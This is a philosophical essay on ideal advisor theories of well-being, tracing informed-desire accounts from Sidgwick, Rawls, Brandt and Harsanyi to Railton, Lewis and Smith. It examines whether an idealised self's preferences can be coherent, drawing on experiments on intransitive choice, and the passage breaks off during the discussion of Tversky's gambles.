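# Ideal advisor theories of value and the coherence of one person's idealised preferences

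## What it means to ask what an idealised self would want

Ideal advisor theories hold that something is good for a person if an idealised version of that person, better informed and more rational, would want the actual person to want or pursue it. The theories grew out of a problem with a simpler view, that whatever a person wants is good for them. Suppose a thirsty person wants to drink what is in a glass because they think it is water, but it is bleach. On the simpler view, drinking the bleach is good for them. Luke Muehlhauser and a co-author who posted as crazy88 began a 2013 article on ideal advisors and artificial intelligence with this example. They first considered the natural solution, which is to ask what the person would want if they knew what was in the glass.

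Actual desires can mislead, because people sometimes want things that would not benefit them and have no desire for things that would. In *Subjectivism and Idealization*, Sobel (2009) describes a woman who desperately wants to marry her high-school sweetheart, unaware that they are incompatible and the marriage would be miserable. He also supposes that he has no desire for pineapple now but would love it if he tried it.

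The pineapple is a harder case than the bleach. The person who reaches for the glass of bleach wants water and falsely believes the glass contains it. Once they lose that belief, they will go to the tap to satisfy the desire they already had. Tasting pineapple for the first time is more like acquiring a new desire (unless we assume everyone already wants whatever tastes good to them). Idealising someone can therefore mean serving their existing ends better or giving them new ones, and theorists disagree about whether to allow the latter. Greaves and Lederman (2016), in *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-being*, note that some require idealised preferences to agree with the person's actual fundamental values, while others accept a change in those values so long as the idealisation would produce it.

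### Personal good and the informed self

Personal good, also called well-being or non-moral good, is what makes a life go well for the person living it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Well-Being* restricts the concept to what is ultimately good for someone, rather than useful for getting something else. Visiting a friend might be part of a person's well-being, but the train ticket they bought to get there is not. Hedonists think that well-being consists in pleasure. Objective list theorists think that it includes things like friendship or understanding, whether or not the person wants them. Ideal advisor theorists are among those who tie it to what people want. According to Loeb's (1995) *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good*, such views appeal largely because they make a person's good depend on something in that person, and because other views leave it less clear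 why anyone should take an interest in their own good. An ideal advisor theory does have to exclude some preferences. A person may prefer that a charity have their money, but satisfying that preference need not make their own life go better. Greaves and Lederman would therefore count only preferences about the person's own life.

The actual self is the person as they are, and the informed self is the same person after idealisation. *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires* (Shemmer 2011) uses nearly these terms and builds up the informed self one requirement at a time. Theorists usually improve four things about the person.

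The most obvious idealisation is knowledge of the facts, such as what is in the glass. In a milder example from Greaves and Lederman, Ahmed wants to catch the 7pm train and believes he must leave home at 6. He could leave at 6.30 and still catch it, and he would rather have the extra half hour at home.

Idealisation can also add vivid acquaintance with the options. Shemmer points out that someone choosing between two films could read everything about both and still not know what effect watching them would have, because only a person who has experienced the films knows that. Norlin (1995) accordingly describes an informed person as one who understands her situation and her possible lives imaginatively as well as intellectually. A full-information account is one that idealises mainly by supplying facts and this kind of understanding.

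Better reasoning is a separate improvement from better information, since Ahmed could have the right timetable and walking time and still get the subtraction wrong. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists freedom from logical error alongside awareness of all relevant facts. Shemmer adds instrumental rationality, which means that the person's desires fit with each other and with their information.

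The last condition is time to reflect. A person might abandon a career plan after thinking about it for a month, without learning any new facts. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* describes one proposal for what a very capable AI should aim at. The proposal includes time to reflect among its conditions by supposing that people would think as fast as the AI and consider all the arguments.

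Kindness and good judgement about what matters are deliberately left off the list. If the informed self must by definition be benevolent towards the actual self, then it must want what is good for the actual self, and "good for" is the notion the theory was supposed to explain. Shemmer therefore rejects the benevolence requirement as circular. Greaves and Lederman similarly refuse to call it irrational to prefer a life spent counting blades of grass, because the only ground for calling it that would be a prior claim that such a life is worthless.

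Theorists can specify the improved person in two ways. They can idealise in the narrow sense, describing a perfected self directly, for instance one with unlimited speed of thought. Or they can extrapolate, specifying changes or experiences, such as ten more years of reading and argument, and working out what self would result. Muehlhauser and crazy88, who draw this distinction, point out that an extrapolated self need not be ideal in any respect, since ten years of reading might make someone worse. They also use "idealised" to cover both, which is common.

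### Why the informed self gives advice

What is good for the actual self can't simply be whatever the informed self wants, because the informed self's wants suit its own situation, which differs from the actual self's. Someone who plans to go to the cinema would do well to look up the session times, but their informed self has no wish to look them up because it already knows them. Shemmer gives a more serious case, a labourer with little education whose informed self has learned mathematics and enjoyed proving complicated theorems. The informed self now wants to work on a difficult mathematical question, which has little bearing on what would be a good life for the labourer.

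The remedy is to ask instead what the informed self would want the actual self to want, given the actual self's situation. The labourer's counterpart can then recommend something other than theorems, and the filmgoer's counterpart can recommend checking the times. This change makes the informed self an advisor, and philosophers took about a century to make it, from Henry Sidgwick in 1874 to Peter Railton in 1986.

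If the advisor does recommend something, the recommendation might ground value, meaning that the advisor's preference makes the thing good for the person, or it might only track value, meaning that the preference indicates a goodness that exists anyway. Ice cream is a good candidate for grounding, because it is hard to see what could make pistachio the best flavour for someone other than their liking it best. A careful taster will still cleanse their palate between samples and vary the order, but as Sobel explains, those precautions serve to show them accurately what each flavour is like for them. The philosopher David Enoch uses a watch as an example of tracking. Charging the battery makes the watch a better guide to the time, and this makes sense because the time does not depend on the watch.

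Grounding and tracking can produce the same list of good things, so the difference is easy to overlook, but it matters when the procedure yields conflicting preferences. If the preferences only track a person's good, they are like a watch that gives two readings. At least one reading is wrong, and the time is unaffected. If the preferences ground the person's good, no further fact can settle the conflict, which is then in the good itself. Sobel defends the grounding view. Enoch objects that its defenders are not entitled to idealise at all.

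### An advisor is not an impartial observer

Moral philosophers also use a different hypothetical figure, the ideal observer. Kawall calls Roderick Firth's 1952 article "Ethical Absolutism and the Ideal Observer" perhaps the best-known explicit defence of ideal observer theory, and notes that philosophers have also read David Hume and Adam Smith as holding versions of it. Firth's observer knows every non-moral fact, can vividly imagine what anything would be like, and is disinterested, dispassionate and consistent. On Firth's theory, calling an act right or wrong makes a claim about how such an observer would react to it.

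Ideal observer and ideal advisor theories both rest on the reactions of someone who does not exist, but they have little else in common. The ideal observer is nobody in particular and provides one standard for everybody, whereas each person has their own ideal advisor, a version of them who starts from their concerns. Suppose two colleagues apply for the same job. Each one's advisor may want that colleague to get it without contradicting the other, since the job may well be good for either of them. If the colleagues instead disagree about who ought to get the job, they make incompatible claims about how a single observer would react, and at least one of them is mistaken. *Absolutist-Dispositional Meta-Ethics and Genuine Moral Disagreement* (2022) defends Firth's ideal observer theory on roughly this ground, that it leaves room for real moral disagreement.

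### Preferences, cycles and gaps

A preference compares two objects, whereas a desire has only one. Greaves and Lederman object that a theory that merely counted satisfied desires would rate getting a bicycle as highly as getting a good job, and they think the obvious response is to turn to preferences instead. A preference, in the sense of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Preferences* (2006), is a subjective comparative evaluation in which someone prefers x to y. If they rate the two as equal, they are indifferent between them.

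Theorists of rational choice commonly require a person's preferences to be complete and transitive. Preferences are complete if, for any two options, the person either prefers one or is indifferent between them. They are transitive if, whenever the person prefers x to y and y to z, they also prefer x to z. Preferences that form a cycle violate transitivity. Greaves and Lederman imagine a person who prefers ice cream to pie, pie to cake, and cake to ice cream.

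A utility function assigns a number to each option in such a way that the preferred option always has the higher number. Preferences are coherent if some utility function can represent them. No utility function can represent a cycle. Suppose that a person prefers x to y, y to z and z to x, and that some utility function u fits these preferences:

1. They prefer x to y, so u(x) > u(y).
2. They prefer y to z, so u(y) > u(z), and therefore u(x) > u(z).
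3. They prefer z to x, so u(z) > u(x), which contradicts line 2.

The same argument works for a cycle of any length. It poses a problem for anyone who wants preferences to ground a person's good. Greaves and Lederman find it highly plausible that well-being cannot be cyclic, meaning that a person cannot be better off in A than in B, better off in B than in C, and better off in C than in A. A few philosophers, including Larry Temkin, dispute this. If an informed self had cyclic preferences, an ideal advisor theorist would have to accept cyclic well-being or explain why some of the advisor's preferences do not count.

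Perhaps an informed self would have no cycles, as Greaves and Lederman assume. On their account, the conditions of rationality remove the cycle, just as the conditions of information remove Ahmed's mistake about the train. But the two faults are not much alike. In *Rational Intransitive Preferences*, Baumann (2022) describes Fred, who is choosing between pizza for $2, spaghetti for $4 and saltimbocca (a veal dish) for $6. He prefers the spaghetti to the pizza because it is much better and $2 hardly matters to him. For the same reasons, he prefers the saltimbocca to the spaghetti. But a difference of $4 does matter to him, so he prefers the pizza to the saltimbocca.

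Baumann assigns numbers to the comparisons. With each step up, Fred gains 0.3 in taste and loses 0.001 in money, a net gain of 0.299. Going back from saltimbocca to pizza, he loses 0.6 in taste and gains 0.799 in money, a net gain of 0.199. All three moves therefore look like improvements. Fred is not confused about any price or dish, so there is no fact that would correct him the way "that's bleach" would. Baumann concludes that Fred is not irrational, and that rationality requires transitivity only where people compare options on a single criterion, or on several criteria whose weight grows in proportion.

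The numbers show that such a pattern is possible, but they are less convincing as a defence of Fred, to whom $4 has to matter about eight hundred times as much as $2. We would expect a reflective person to notice that two negligible sums had added up to a considerable one, and to reconsider whether each was negligible. Even if we stipulate that Fred's informed self has transitive preferences, that does not determine which preference he gives up. If he keeps the other two and lets them settle the order, dropping his preference for spaghetti over pizza puts pizza at the top, dropping saltimbocca over spaghetti puts spaghetti there, and dropping pizza over saltimbocca puts saltimbocca there. Any of the three lunches could therefore turn out to be best for him.

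A gap, unlike a cycle, is a pair of options between which a person has no preference but is not indifferent either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who cannot say whether they would prefer the destruction of the pyramids at Giza or the extinction of the giant panda. If they were indifferent, a trivial improvement to one option, such as sparing one small pyramid, should make them prefer it, but for many people it would not.

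Gaps violate completeness, but they do much less damage than cycles. Where a person has no preference between two options, a utility function in the sense above may put either one higher, so many functions fit a set of preferences that has a gap but is otherwise orderly, while none fits a set with a cycle. (Economists often also require that equal numbers mean indifference and that a higher number always mean a preference. No function meets that requirement if there is a gap.) An advisor with a gap can still warn against the bleach, though it has no recommendation between certain pairs of options. Fred's preferences form a cycle, so whichever lunch he considers, he likes another one better.

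Idealisation is also more likely to fill some gaps in a person's preferences than others. Often a person has no preference because they have not looked into the matter, and an informed self would have done so. In other cases, reflection could lead to any of several preferences, and nothing settles which. Some options may also differ in ways that cannot be compared on one scale, however much the person thinks about them, and then the informed self would have no preference either.

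With the glass of bleach, there is one fact to learn and hardly any doubt about what the person will want after learning it. We can't be as sure about choices between whole lives, which raise two questions. The first is whether there is a single informed self to consult. A person informed at twenty and the same person informed at sixty might advise differently, and Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argued that the whole approach is unworkable. The second is whether a single informed self would have a consistent ordering of the options. Answering one question does not settle the other, but the two interact. Suppose three informed versions of one person rank three options. One ranks x above y above z, another y above z above x, and the third z above x above y. Two of the three prefer x to y, two prefer y to z, and two prefer z to x, so deciding by majority gives the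 person cyclic preferences even though each advisor's ranking is consistent.

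## From informed desire to the advice of an ideal self, 1874 to 1994

Before anyone consulted a person's own informed self, John Stuart Mill consulted other people. In *Utilitarianism* (1861) he wanted to show that some pleasures are better in kind than others, and he left the ranking to those who had experience of both:

*One pleasure is more desirable than another if all or almost all of those who know both decidedly prefer it, apart from any feeling of moral obligation.*

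If these competent judges disagreed, Mill let the majority decide. His test corrects for inexperience, since someone who has only played draughts can't say whether chess is better. But it judges the pleasures of a person with unusual tastes by the preferences of people who don't share them. And because the majority decides between two pleasures at a time, three judges could rank one pleasure above a second, the second above a third, and the third above the first, just as three informed versions of one person could.

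### Sidgwick's forecast

Henry Sidgwick made each person the judge of their own good. *The Methods of Ethics* went through seven editions between 1874 and 1907, and in the last Sidgwick began from Thomas Hobbes's view that a man calls good whatever he desires. The obvious objection is that people often desire what they know to be bad for them, such as champagne that is sure to disagree with them. Unlike in the example of the glass of bleach, the drinker already knows about the bad effects, so more facts won't help. Sidgwick thought the drinker foresees these effects without feeling them in advance, and the thought of them therefore does too little to weaken the desire.

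Sidgwick found two other faults in desire as a measure of value. What a person wants may disappoint them when they get it, even apart from its consequences. And a prudent person tries not to long for things they cannot bring about, such as fine weather or great wealth, but does not think them any less good. He therefore called something desirable to the degree that a person would desire it if they thought it attainable and had a perfect forecast, "emotional as well as intellectual", of what having it would be like.

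A perfect forecast of drinking the champagne is still not a forecast of the hangover, so Sidgwick had to bring in consequences as well. It might seem enough to say that the person foresees the consequences of what they are about to do and wants to do it anyway. Sidgwick disagreed, because some conduct changes what people want. Someone could sink into the life of "a contented pig" and never regret it, having lost the desire for anything better. To rule this out, he had the person compare all the available courses from where they stand now:

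*A person's good on the whole is what they would now desire and seek if they accurately foresaw all the consequences of every course open to them, and adequately realised those consequences in imagination.*

Because the formula includes the word "now", the pig cannot judge its own case, and the answer depends on when the question is asked. If a person's dispositions change between twenty and sixty, the same complete forecast might lead them to seek different things at the two ages, and the formula gives no reason to prefer either answer.

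Sidgwick thought the formula intelligible and admissible, and he noted that it explains good entirely in terms of actual or hypothetical fact, without any separate judgement of value. But he didn't adopt it, because he thought it closer to common sense to say that the calm desire for one's own good has authority over conflicting desires. He preferred to define that good as what one would desire if one's desires were in harmony with reason. The later theorists who borrowed from him mostly kept the prediction of what a person would desire and dropped the claim that the desire for one's own good has authority.

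### Plans, therapy and true preferences

On Sidgwick's formula, the desires that are strongest after the forecast simply win (he himself called it a "composition of impulsive forces"). John Rawls gave the person more of a choice to make. According to Heathwood (2014), in *Desire-Fulfillment Theory*, Sidgwick's formula inspired the account of a person's good in Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1971):

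*A person's good depends on the long-term plan of life they would choose after careful reflection on all the relevant facts and on what carrying out each plan would be like.*

Someone who wants to train as a surgeon, raise children and sail round the world may still want all three however much they learn. A plan lets them put these desires in order, or give one up for the sake of the others. On Rawls's account, the person first discards any plan that fails elementary principles of rational choice, such as taking effective means to one's ends, and then looks for the plan that best realises their more fundamental desires. This won't always be the plan that satisfies the most desires because, as Heathwood points out, a person may prefer a life that contains less preference satisfaction.

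Rawls did not restrict what a rational plan could be about. He gave the example of a man who counts blades of grass, and accepted that if this really was his rational plan, counting grass was the man's good.

Reflecting carefully on a plan may not shift a desire that has deep roots, and then the plan will be built around a desire the person would be better off without. In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), Richard Brandt therefore put desires through a process that he called cognitive psychotherapy. He had in mind desires that rest on false beliefs, that people absorb uncritically from their culture, that generalise from an untypical case, or that early deprivation has exaggerated. Take a man who has dreaded all dogs since one bit him when he was four. He may know perfectly well that most dogs are harmless. His therapy would go roughly as follows:

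1. He gathers the relevant information, meaning whatever the science of his day and publicly accessible evidence support, so far as thinking about it would affect his aversion.
2. He represents this information to himself as vividly as he can, with his full attention.
3. He does so repeatedly and at the right moments, for instance when he sees a dog and the dread begins.
4. He keeps out other influences, such as somebody's prestige, loaded language, rewards and punishments, or an artificially induced mood.

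Brandt called a desire rational if it would survive this process or if the process would produce it, and he proposed that we use the word "good" accordingly:

*Something is good for a person if they would desire it after cognitive psychotherapy.*

The repetition makes sense if desires and aversions form by association. Hearing once that most dogs are harmless won't undo a dread of dogs, but dwelling on it whenever a dog appears might. This makes Brandt's account more testable than Sidgwick's, since a person could at least attempt the therapy. But the therapy examines desires one at a time. Fred's three preferences about lunch may not rest on any false belief or childhood trauma, so all three could survive the therapy and still form a circle.

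Economists reached informed preferences by another route. Heathwood describes how early welfare economists such as A. C. Pigou thought that welfare consisted in states of consciousness, and used desires and money only to measure it. Later economists came to regard the satisfaction of preferences as welfare itself. John Harsanyi, one of these later economists, held that a person's own wants and preferences are the ultimate criterion of what is good for that person.

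Put that baldly, the principle would recommend the bleach again. In "Morality and the Theory of Rational Behaviour", an essay of 1977 that he reprinted in 1982, Harsanyi therefore distinguished manifest preferences, which show in a person's behaviour, from true preferences:

*One option is better for a person than another if they would prefer it given all the relevant factual information, the greatest possible care in reasoning, and the state of mind most conducive to rational choice.*

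The condition on state of mind covers people who have the facts and can reason but are too frightened or furious to do so. The formula also applies to a comparison of two options, whereas Brandt's therapy tests a single desire, and economists need comparisons to assign utilities. Harsanyi assumed that rational preferences satisfy the axioms that allow a utility function to represent them. But Fred might well discover through careful reasoning that his preferences are circular without learning which one to give up.

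### Whose wants count

Sidgwick, Rawls, Brandt and Harsanyi all explained a person's good in terms of what that person would want for themselves if they were better informed. This causes trouble whenever being informed changes what the person needs. A filmgoer who doesn't know the session times needs to look them up, but their informed self already knows them and doesn't want to look them up. On these accounts, then, checking the times is no part of the filmgoer's good.

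The same goes for any other information. A fully informed person wants no more of it for themselves because they already have it all, so the older formulas imply that finding something out is never good for anyone.

A defender of the older formulas could reply that looking up a film time is only a means to seeing the film, which the informed self still wants to do, and that a theory of well-being only has to get the ends right. This reply handles the film example, but it fails when people enjoy finding things out for its own sake. Someone halfway through a detective novel wants to discover who did it, but their informed self already knows and so has no such desire.

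The older formulas can also count too many things as good for a person. The philosopher James Griffin, whom Heathwood quotes, granted that he would want different things if he fully appreciated every possible object of desire. But he had not been through that education, and he thought that giving him caviar before he had trained his palate would do him no favour. If what his informed self wants counts as good for him, we have to say that the caviar benefits him.

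Robert Shope described the general mistake in a 1978 article and called it the conditional fallacy. A philosopher commits it by explaining a fact in terms of what would happen if some condition held, while overlooking that the condition would change that fact. Suppose someone defines a dark room as one in which a person who switched on the light would see darkness. No room would count as dark, because switching on the light removes the darkness. In the same way, telling the filmgoer the session times removes the ignorance that made it good to look them up. In 1999 Robert Johnson applied the fallacy to theories of reasons for action. His example was a man with the delusion that he is James Bond. The man has good reason to see a psychiatrist, but a fully rational version of him would have no delusion and so no such reason.

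Copying one's ideal self can also do harm. In "Internal Reasons" (1995), Michael Smith adapted Gary Watson's example of a squash player who has just suffered a humiliating defeat. If the player were fully rational, he would calmly cross the court to shake his opponent's hand. In fact he is so angry that he will hit his opponent in the face with his racket if he gets that close, so he should leave the court. Smith distinguished treating the ideal self as an example to imitate from treating it as a source of advice, and only the advice would help this player.

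### Railton's traveller

Peter Railton had already given the advice version of the theory a decade earlier. Railton (1986), in *Moral Realism*, started with an actual person, A, and imagined giving A unlimited powers of thought and imagination, along with full information about A's own body, mind, circumstances and history. The result is A+, who also never errs in choosing means to ends. Railton then set aside what A+ wants for himself and looked at what A+ would want on A's behalf:

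*Something is good for A if A+ would want A to want it, or to seek it, were A+ to find himself in A's actual condition and circumstances.*

This makes A+ an advisor. In *Three Rival Versions of Nonmoral Goodness*, Loughran credits Connie Rosati with naming such theories "Ideal Advisor" theories.

Railton's example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels miserable in a foreign country. He craves a tall glass of milk because it is familiar and he wants to settle his stomach. His idealised self, Lonnie-Plus, can see that he is homesick but also dehydrated, which travellers often can't tell from how they feel. Milk is hard to digest, so it would upset his stomach further and make the dehydration worse. Plenty of clear fluids would soon make him feel better and would even help with the homesickness, but Lonnie-Plus also knows how distasteful Lonnie would find them. Taking all this into account, Lonnie-Plus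 might want himself, if he were in Lonnie's place, to want clear fluids instead of milk, or at least to act as though he did. Clear fluids are therefore good for Lonnie, although he doesn't want any.

Lonnie's case doesn't by itself require the new formula. If he had learned that he was dehydrated, he might have wanted clear fluids too, and Harsanyi could have called this his true preference. Railton's version does better when becoming informed changes what suits a person. Someone who knew everything would want himself to look up when a film starts if he were in the position of a filmgoer who didn't know. Likewise, Griffin's advisor can take account of his untrained palate, and the squash player's advisor can take account of his temper.

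On Railton's account, Lonnie has an interest in clear fluids because of facts about Lonnie, including the state of his body, his present tastes and his ability to acquire new ones. Lonnie-Plus would base his view on these facts, so his wanting something tracks Lonnie's good and does not make the thing good. Railton compared this to the decay of a sample of uranium. If the objective probability of a certain rate of decay is one fifth, that explains why an ideally informed person would put it at one fifth, not the other way round. Railton's theory still differs from an objective list, because the facts that make up Lonnie's good are facts about how he is disposed to want things, and those facts could be different for another traveller.

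It matters for Railton that A+ gives a clear answer. He spoke of A+'s views as generating a ranking of what is better and worse for A. He allowed for ties, saying that if A+ found several sets of wants equally appealing, then A's good would be plural without being problematic. He was more worried that A+ might not be definite enough to have one set of views, and in a footnote he suggested two ways of answering this:

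- We are often fairly sure how a small change in belief would change a person's desires. We know, for example, that Lonnie would no longer want to act on his craving if he learned what milk would do to him. A+ could be the end of a long series of such small changes, provided that the order of the changes makes no difference in the end.
- People's desires tend to vary with their beliefs, so people who come to believe the same things often come to want more of the same things. If the description of A+ settles everything that A+ believes, it may settle most of what A+ wants.

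Railton called each of these conditions a big "if", and neither would rule out cyclical preferences. A+ might have definite desires and still prefer x to y, y to z, and z to x. Railton stipulated that A+ is instrumentally rational, but instrumental rationality concerns how to pursue ends and doesn't obviously settle how to rank them.

Ordinary experience gives Railton's theory some support. Suppose Lonnie drinks the milk and feels worse. He then sees a sign for 7-Up, which is also familiar, drinks several bottles, and recovers by morning. After more trips and more upset stomachs, he comes to want clear drinks when he is ill abroad, perhaps without learning why they work. Railton thought that people's wants often move towards their interests through this kind of trial and error, which helps to explain why they come to want what they do. His theory also explains why Tad, another traveller in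 the same condition who happens to want clear fluids, recovers while Lonnie is still listless.

Lonnie's case is better evidence about needs than about whole lives. Lonnie feels the effects of a drink within hours and can try again on the next trip. Railton also described an undergraduate who expected to become a mathematician but changed his mind after taking courses in mathematics and philosophy. Feedback on a choice like that is slower, and a person gets few attempts. Railton admitted that the mechanism is unreliable and that many people never discover some of their most fundamental interests.

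### Lewis, Smith and the hope of agreement

In 1989 Smith, Lewis and Johnston, in *Dispositional Theories of Value*, each contributed a paper to a symposium on analysing value by way of our dispositions to respond to things under suitable conditions. David Lewis was interested in value in general, where Railton's formula concerned what is good for a particular person. Lewis began with a schema that equates values with whatever we would be inclined to value if conditions were ideal. He then had to say what valuing is and which conditions are ideal. He took valuing to be desiring to desire, and the ideal conditions to be the fullest possible imaginative acquaintance with the thing:

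*Something is a value if we would be disposed to desire to desire it, were we as fully acquainted with it in imagination as possible.*

Lewis used a second-order desire because people can have desires that they wish they didn't have. A thoughtful addict desires his next dose but doesn't value it, and would gladly be rid of the desire. Railton's formula also includes a desire about a desire, but its purpose is to let A+ want something on behalf of A, who knows less. In Lewis's formula, the person who is fully acquainted with the thing is also the one whose desires are in question. His formula would therefore not count looking up the film times as valuable, because nobody who was already acquainted with them would want to want to look them up.

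Lewis also had to say who "we" are. Egan (2012), in *Relativist Dispositional Theories of Value*, describes nonconvergence as a recurring problem for such theories, since it is unclear what counts as a value if people would respond differently under the ideal conditions. Much of this variation is compatible with a theory of personal good, which allows my advisor and yours to want different things. It is harder to accommodate one person's advisor responding differently depending on how that person became informed.

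Michael Smith bet on convergence. His contribution to the 1989 symposium dealt with a puzzle about moral judgement. The judgement that an act is right seems to express a belief, and it also seems to have a necessary connection with being motivated. But motivation requires a desire, and beliefs and desires are different things. In *The Moral Problem* (1994) he offered a solution that analyses reasons in terms of an advisor:

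*A person has a reason to act in a certain way in their circumstances if, were they fully rational, they would want themselves to act in that way in those circumstances.*

Smith counted a person as fully rational if they had no false beliefs, had all the relevant true ones, and deliberated correctly. Correct deliberation includes making one's desires as coherent and unified as possible. Someone who wants to help a neighbour, a colleague and a stranger on a train, for example, might come to want to help people in need generally, because the general desire makes sense of the particular ones. They might also drop a desire that fits with nothing else they want. Smith emphasised coherence more than any earlier account in this line. For him, desires are coherent when they support and explain one another, which is more demanding than transitivity.

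He then claimed that all fully rational people would converge on what they want done in any given circumstances. He thought a person's preference for wine over beer can be one of those circumstances, so rational people could agree that whoever prefers wine has reason to choose it, without agreeing that everyone should drink the same thing. If they would not converge, he thought, then there are no reasons of the kind we ordinarily talk about.

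Sobel replied in "Do the Desires of Rational Agents Converge?" (1999) that Smith had not given adequate grounds for expecting convergence. The doubt seems right, because coherence is a relation among desires, and many different sets of desires can have it. Two people who start from very different desires could each remove every conflict and end up just as far apart. Even one person could reach different coherent orderings, since Fred could become consistent by dropping any one of his three preferences. To choose between these orderings, Smith would need one of them to be more coherent than the others, or some further standard of rationality. Smith's theory of reasons requires agreement among all rational people, while a theory of one person's good requires it only among that person's possible advisors. That is easier to believe but still needs an argument.

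### The link to motivation

The advice form gets the film times, the caviar and the squash player right, but it somewhat weakens the reason people had for basing a person's good on desires. Loughran traces the appeal of informed-desire accounts to the intuitions that information generally improves a person's desires and that whatever is good for a person must connect with something in them that can motivate them. On the older formulas, the person who would be informed is also the person who would want the thing, but on Railton's, A+ may not want it for himself and A may not want it either, as with Lonnie, who just wants his milk.

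Railton thought enough of a connection remained. Suppose someone wants something but wonders whether it is really good for them. If they learned that their fully informed self would want them not to want it, their doubt would grow, and they would normally feel that this counted against acting on the desire, even if they still wanted it. Railton said that neither reason nor logic need require this change, which could be "merely psychological".

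Smith wanted a tighter connection between judging an option desirable and being motivated to pursue it. He argued in 1989 that someone who deliberates, concludes that an option is desirable and then asks "so what?" has missed the point of deliberating. Exhaustion or despair can stop people from wanting what they judge desirable, so he concluded that someone who makes such a judgment is either motivated or irrational. On his 1994 theory, this is because if Lonnie believes that a fully rational version of himself would want him to drink clear fluids, but he has no desire to drink them, his desires don't fit that belief. Smith counted this as a kind of incoherence, so a rational person would acquire the desire. This still gives Lonnie no motivation to drink them until he forms the belief.

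The man who thinks he is James Bond is a harder case for the advice form. An advisor would tell him to see a psychiatrist, which is the right verdict about what he should do. But his delusion is the reason to go, and he can't act on that reason while he has it, because recognising that he is deluded would end the delusion. Johnson took cases like this to show that the advice form avoids the conditional fallacy only by giving up the idea that a person must be able to act on their reasons. This seems a tolerable loss for a theory of well-being, since treatment would be good for the man whether or not he could ever seek it for the right reason.

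Zhuang (2025), in *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value*, argues that the loss is more serious for things that are good in themselves. He imagines David, who is miserable abroad and wants to turn on a radio that has only boring news. David doesn't know that there is a music festival near his apartment. Zhuang says that if we work out David's good from his present love of music, it isn't independent of his state of mind in the way Railton wanted. If we work it out from the love of music that David-Plus, his idealised self, would have, it has no normative force for David, who may feel nothing for music now. And if we can't tell what David-Plus would want without first knowing that music is good for David, the account is circular.

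Railton has answers to much of this. By independence he meant that a fact holds whether or not we think it does, and facts about David's psychology can be independent in that sense. Railton's advisor also considers the actual David's tastes and what he could learn to like. If David would be bored throughout the concert, David-Plus has no reason to recommend it, and if he would be enjoying himself by the second song, it's odd to say that going would do him no good. Zhuang's case does show, though, how much Railton's theory depends on the advisor adjusting his own tastes to someone else's situation.

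Shemmer made this point. John's wish that his neighbour would clean their shared path more often is evidence of John's goals, but not of what is good for the neighbour. An informed self might likewise want leisure for itself and hard work for its actual counterpart, or, as Heathwood suggests, feel only disdain for someone so ignorant. Making the advisor benevolent by definition would be circular. Shemmer proposed instead that the advisor must be able to justify the advice, at least to someone whom the actual person could reasonably trust, so that the advice doesn't become an imposition.

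Shemmer tested the idea on an informed self who undergoes a religious conversion that the facts permit but don't require. The convert wants his actual self to follow him, though this would be unreasonable from the actual self's standpoint. Shemmer concluded that what is unreasonable for the actual person limits what the advisor can justifiably want for them, so the convert can't simply impose his faith. But an equally informed self who never converted might want the actual person to stay out of the church, even though he and the convert would agree on every fact that either could look up.

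## Experiments on circular preferences, 1954 to 2018

Railton spoke of an advisor's views as generating a ranking, and Harsanyi assumed that rational preferences would satisfy the axioms of utility theory. Decades before Railton wrote, researchers were already testing whether ordinary people rank their options consistently. Experimenters can't study a fully informed self, but they can describe a few simple options completely and see whether people's preferences among them are still circular. If they are, more facts about the options are unlikely to remove the circularity.

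### Choosing a marriage partner

May (1954), in *Intransitivity, utility, and the aggregation of preference patterns*, argued that utility theory cannot capture, even approximately, the preferences that people actually have in many economic situations. Part of his evidence came from 62 college students, who chose between hypothetical marriage partners. In 1988 Bar-Hillel and Margalit, in *How Vicious Are Cycles of Intransitive Choice?*, described the three candidates as follows:

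| Candidate | Intelligence | Looks | Wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | very intelligent | plain | well off |
| B | intelligent | very good looking | poor |
| C | fairly intelligent | good looking | rich |

Suppose a student compares two candidates at a time and picks whoever is better on more of the attributes:

| Pair | Better on intelligence | Better on looks | Better on wealth | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
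| A and B | A | B | A | A |
| B and C | B | B | C | B |
| C and A | A | C | C | C |

The student then prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, each time because the preferred candidate is better on two of the three attributes. Seventeen of the 62 students had this cycle, and none had the reverse cycle. The other 45 ranked the candidates consistently, 21 of them in order of intelligence.

May thought that the 17 were counting attributes. Carelessness could produce the same cycle, if a student ranked by intelligence and slipped only when comparing A with C, but it probably can't account for so many. If a student with a consistent ranking is equally likely to slip in each comparison, the chance of producing this cycle is at most 4 in 27, or about 15%, but 27% of the students in May's experiment produced it.

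The Marquis de Condorcet described this pattern, now called Condorcet's paradox, in voting in 1785. It can also arise when three informed versions of a person, each with a consistent ranking, decide by majority. May's candidates rank ABC by intelligence, BCA by looks and CAB by wealth, so a student who counts attributes is in effect taking a majority vote among three rankings.

Requiring a bigger majority doesn't solve the problem. Bar-Hillel and Margalit imagine options that differ on a dozen equally important attributes. Preferring whichever of two options is better on eleven of them can still lead to a cycle when there are twelve options, although the rule is very tempting.

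Counting attributes ignores how much better one candidate is than another on each one. An informed self could avoid the cycle by weighing these differences, but it would have to decide how much extra wealth makes up for a given shortfall in looks, and no description of the candidates settles that.

### Small differences that add up

May's students considered only one set of candidates. Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, wanted cycles that the same person would repeat, and he designed five gambles to produce them. Each gamble paid either the prize or nothing:

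| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 7/24 | $5.00 | $1.46 |
| b | 8/24 | $4.75 | $1.58 |
| c | 9/24 | $4.50 | $1.69 |
| d | 10/24 | $4.25 | $1.77 |
| e | 11/24 | $4.00 | $1.83 |

Tversky printed the prizes as numbers but showed the chance of winning only as the black part of a disc. Neighbouring discs looked much alike, so he expected some people to ignore the difference and take the larger prize. The difference between the discs for a and e was obvious, so he expected the same people to choose e for its better odds.

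He gave 18 Harvard undergraduates a preliminary test and kept the eight who seemed to choose in this way. They came back once a week for five weeks and chose between each pair 20 times in all, with other gambles mixed in so they would not remember their earlier answers. They knew they would play one of their chosen gambles for money.

People don't always give the same answer to the same question, so Tversky counted someone as preferring x to y if they chose x more than half the time. Consistency then requires weak stochastic transitivity:

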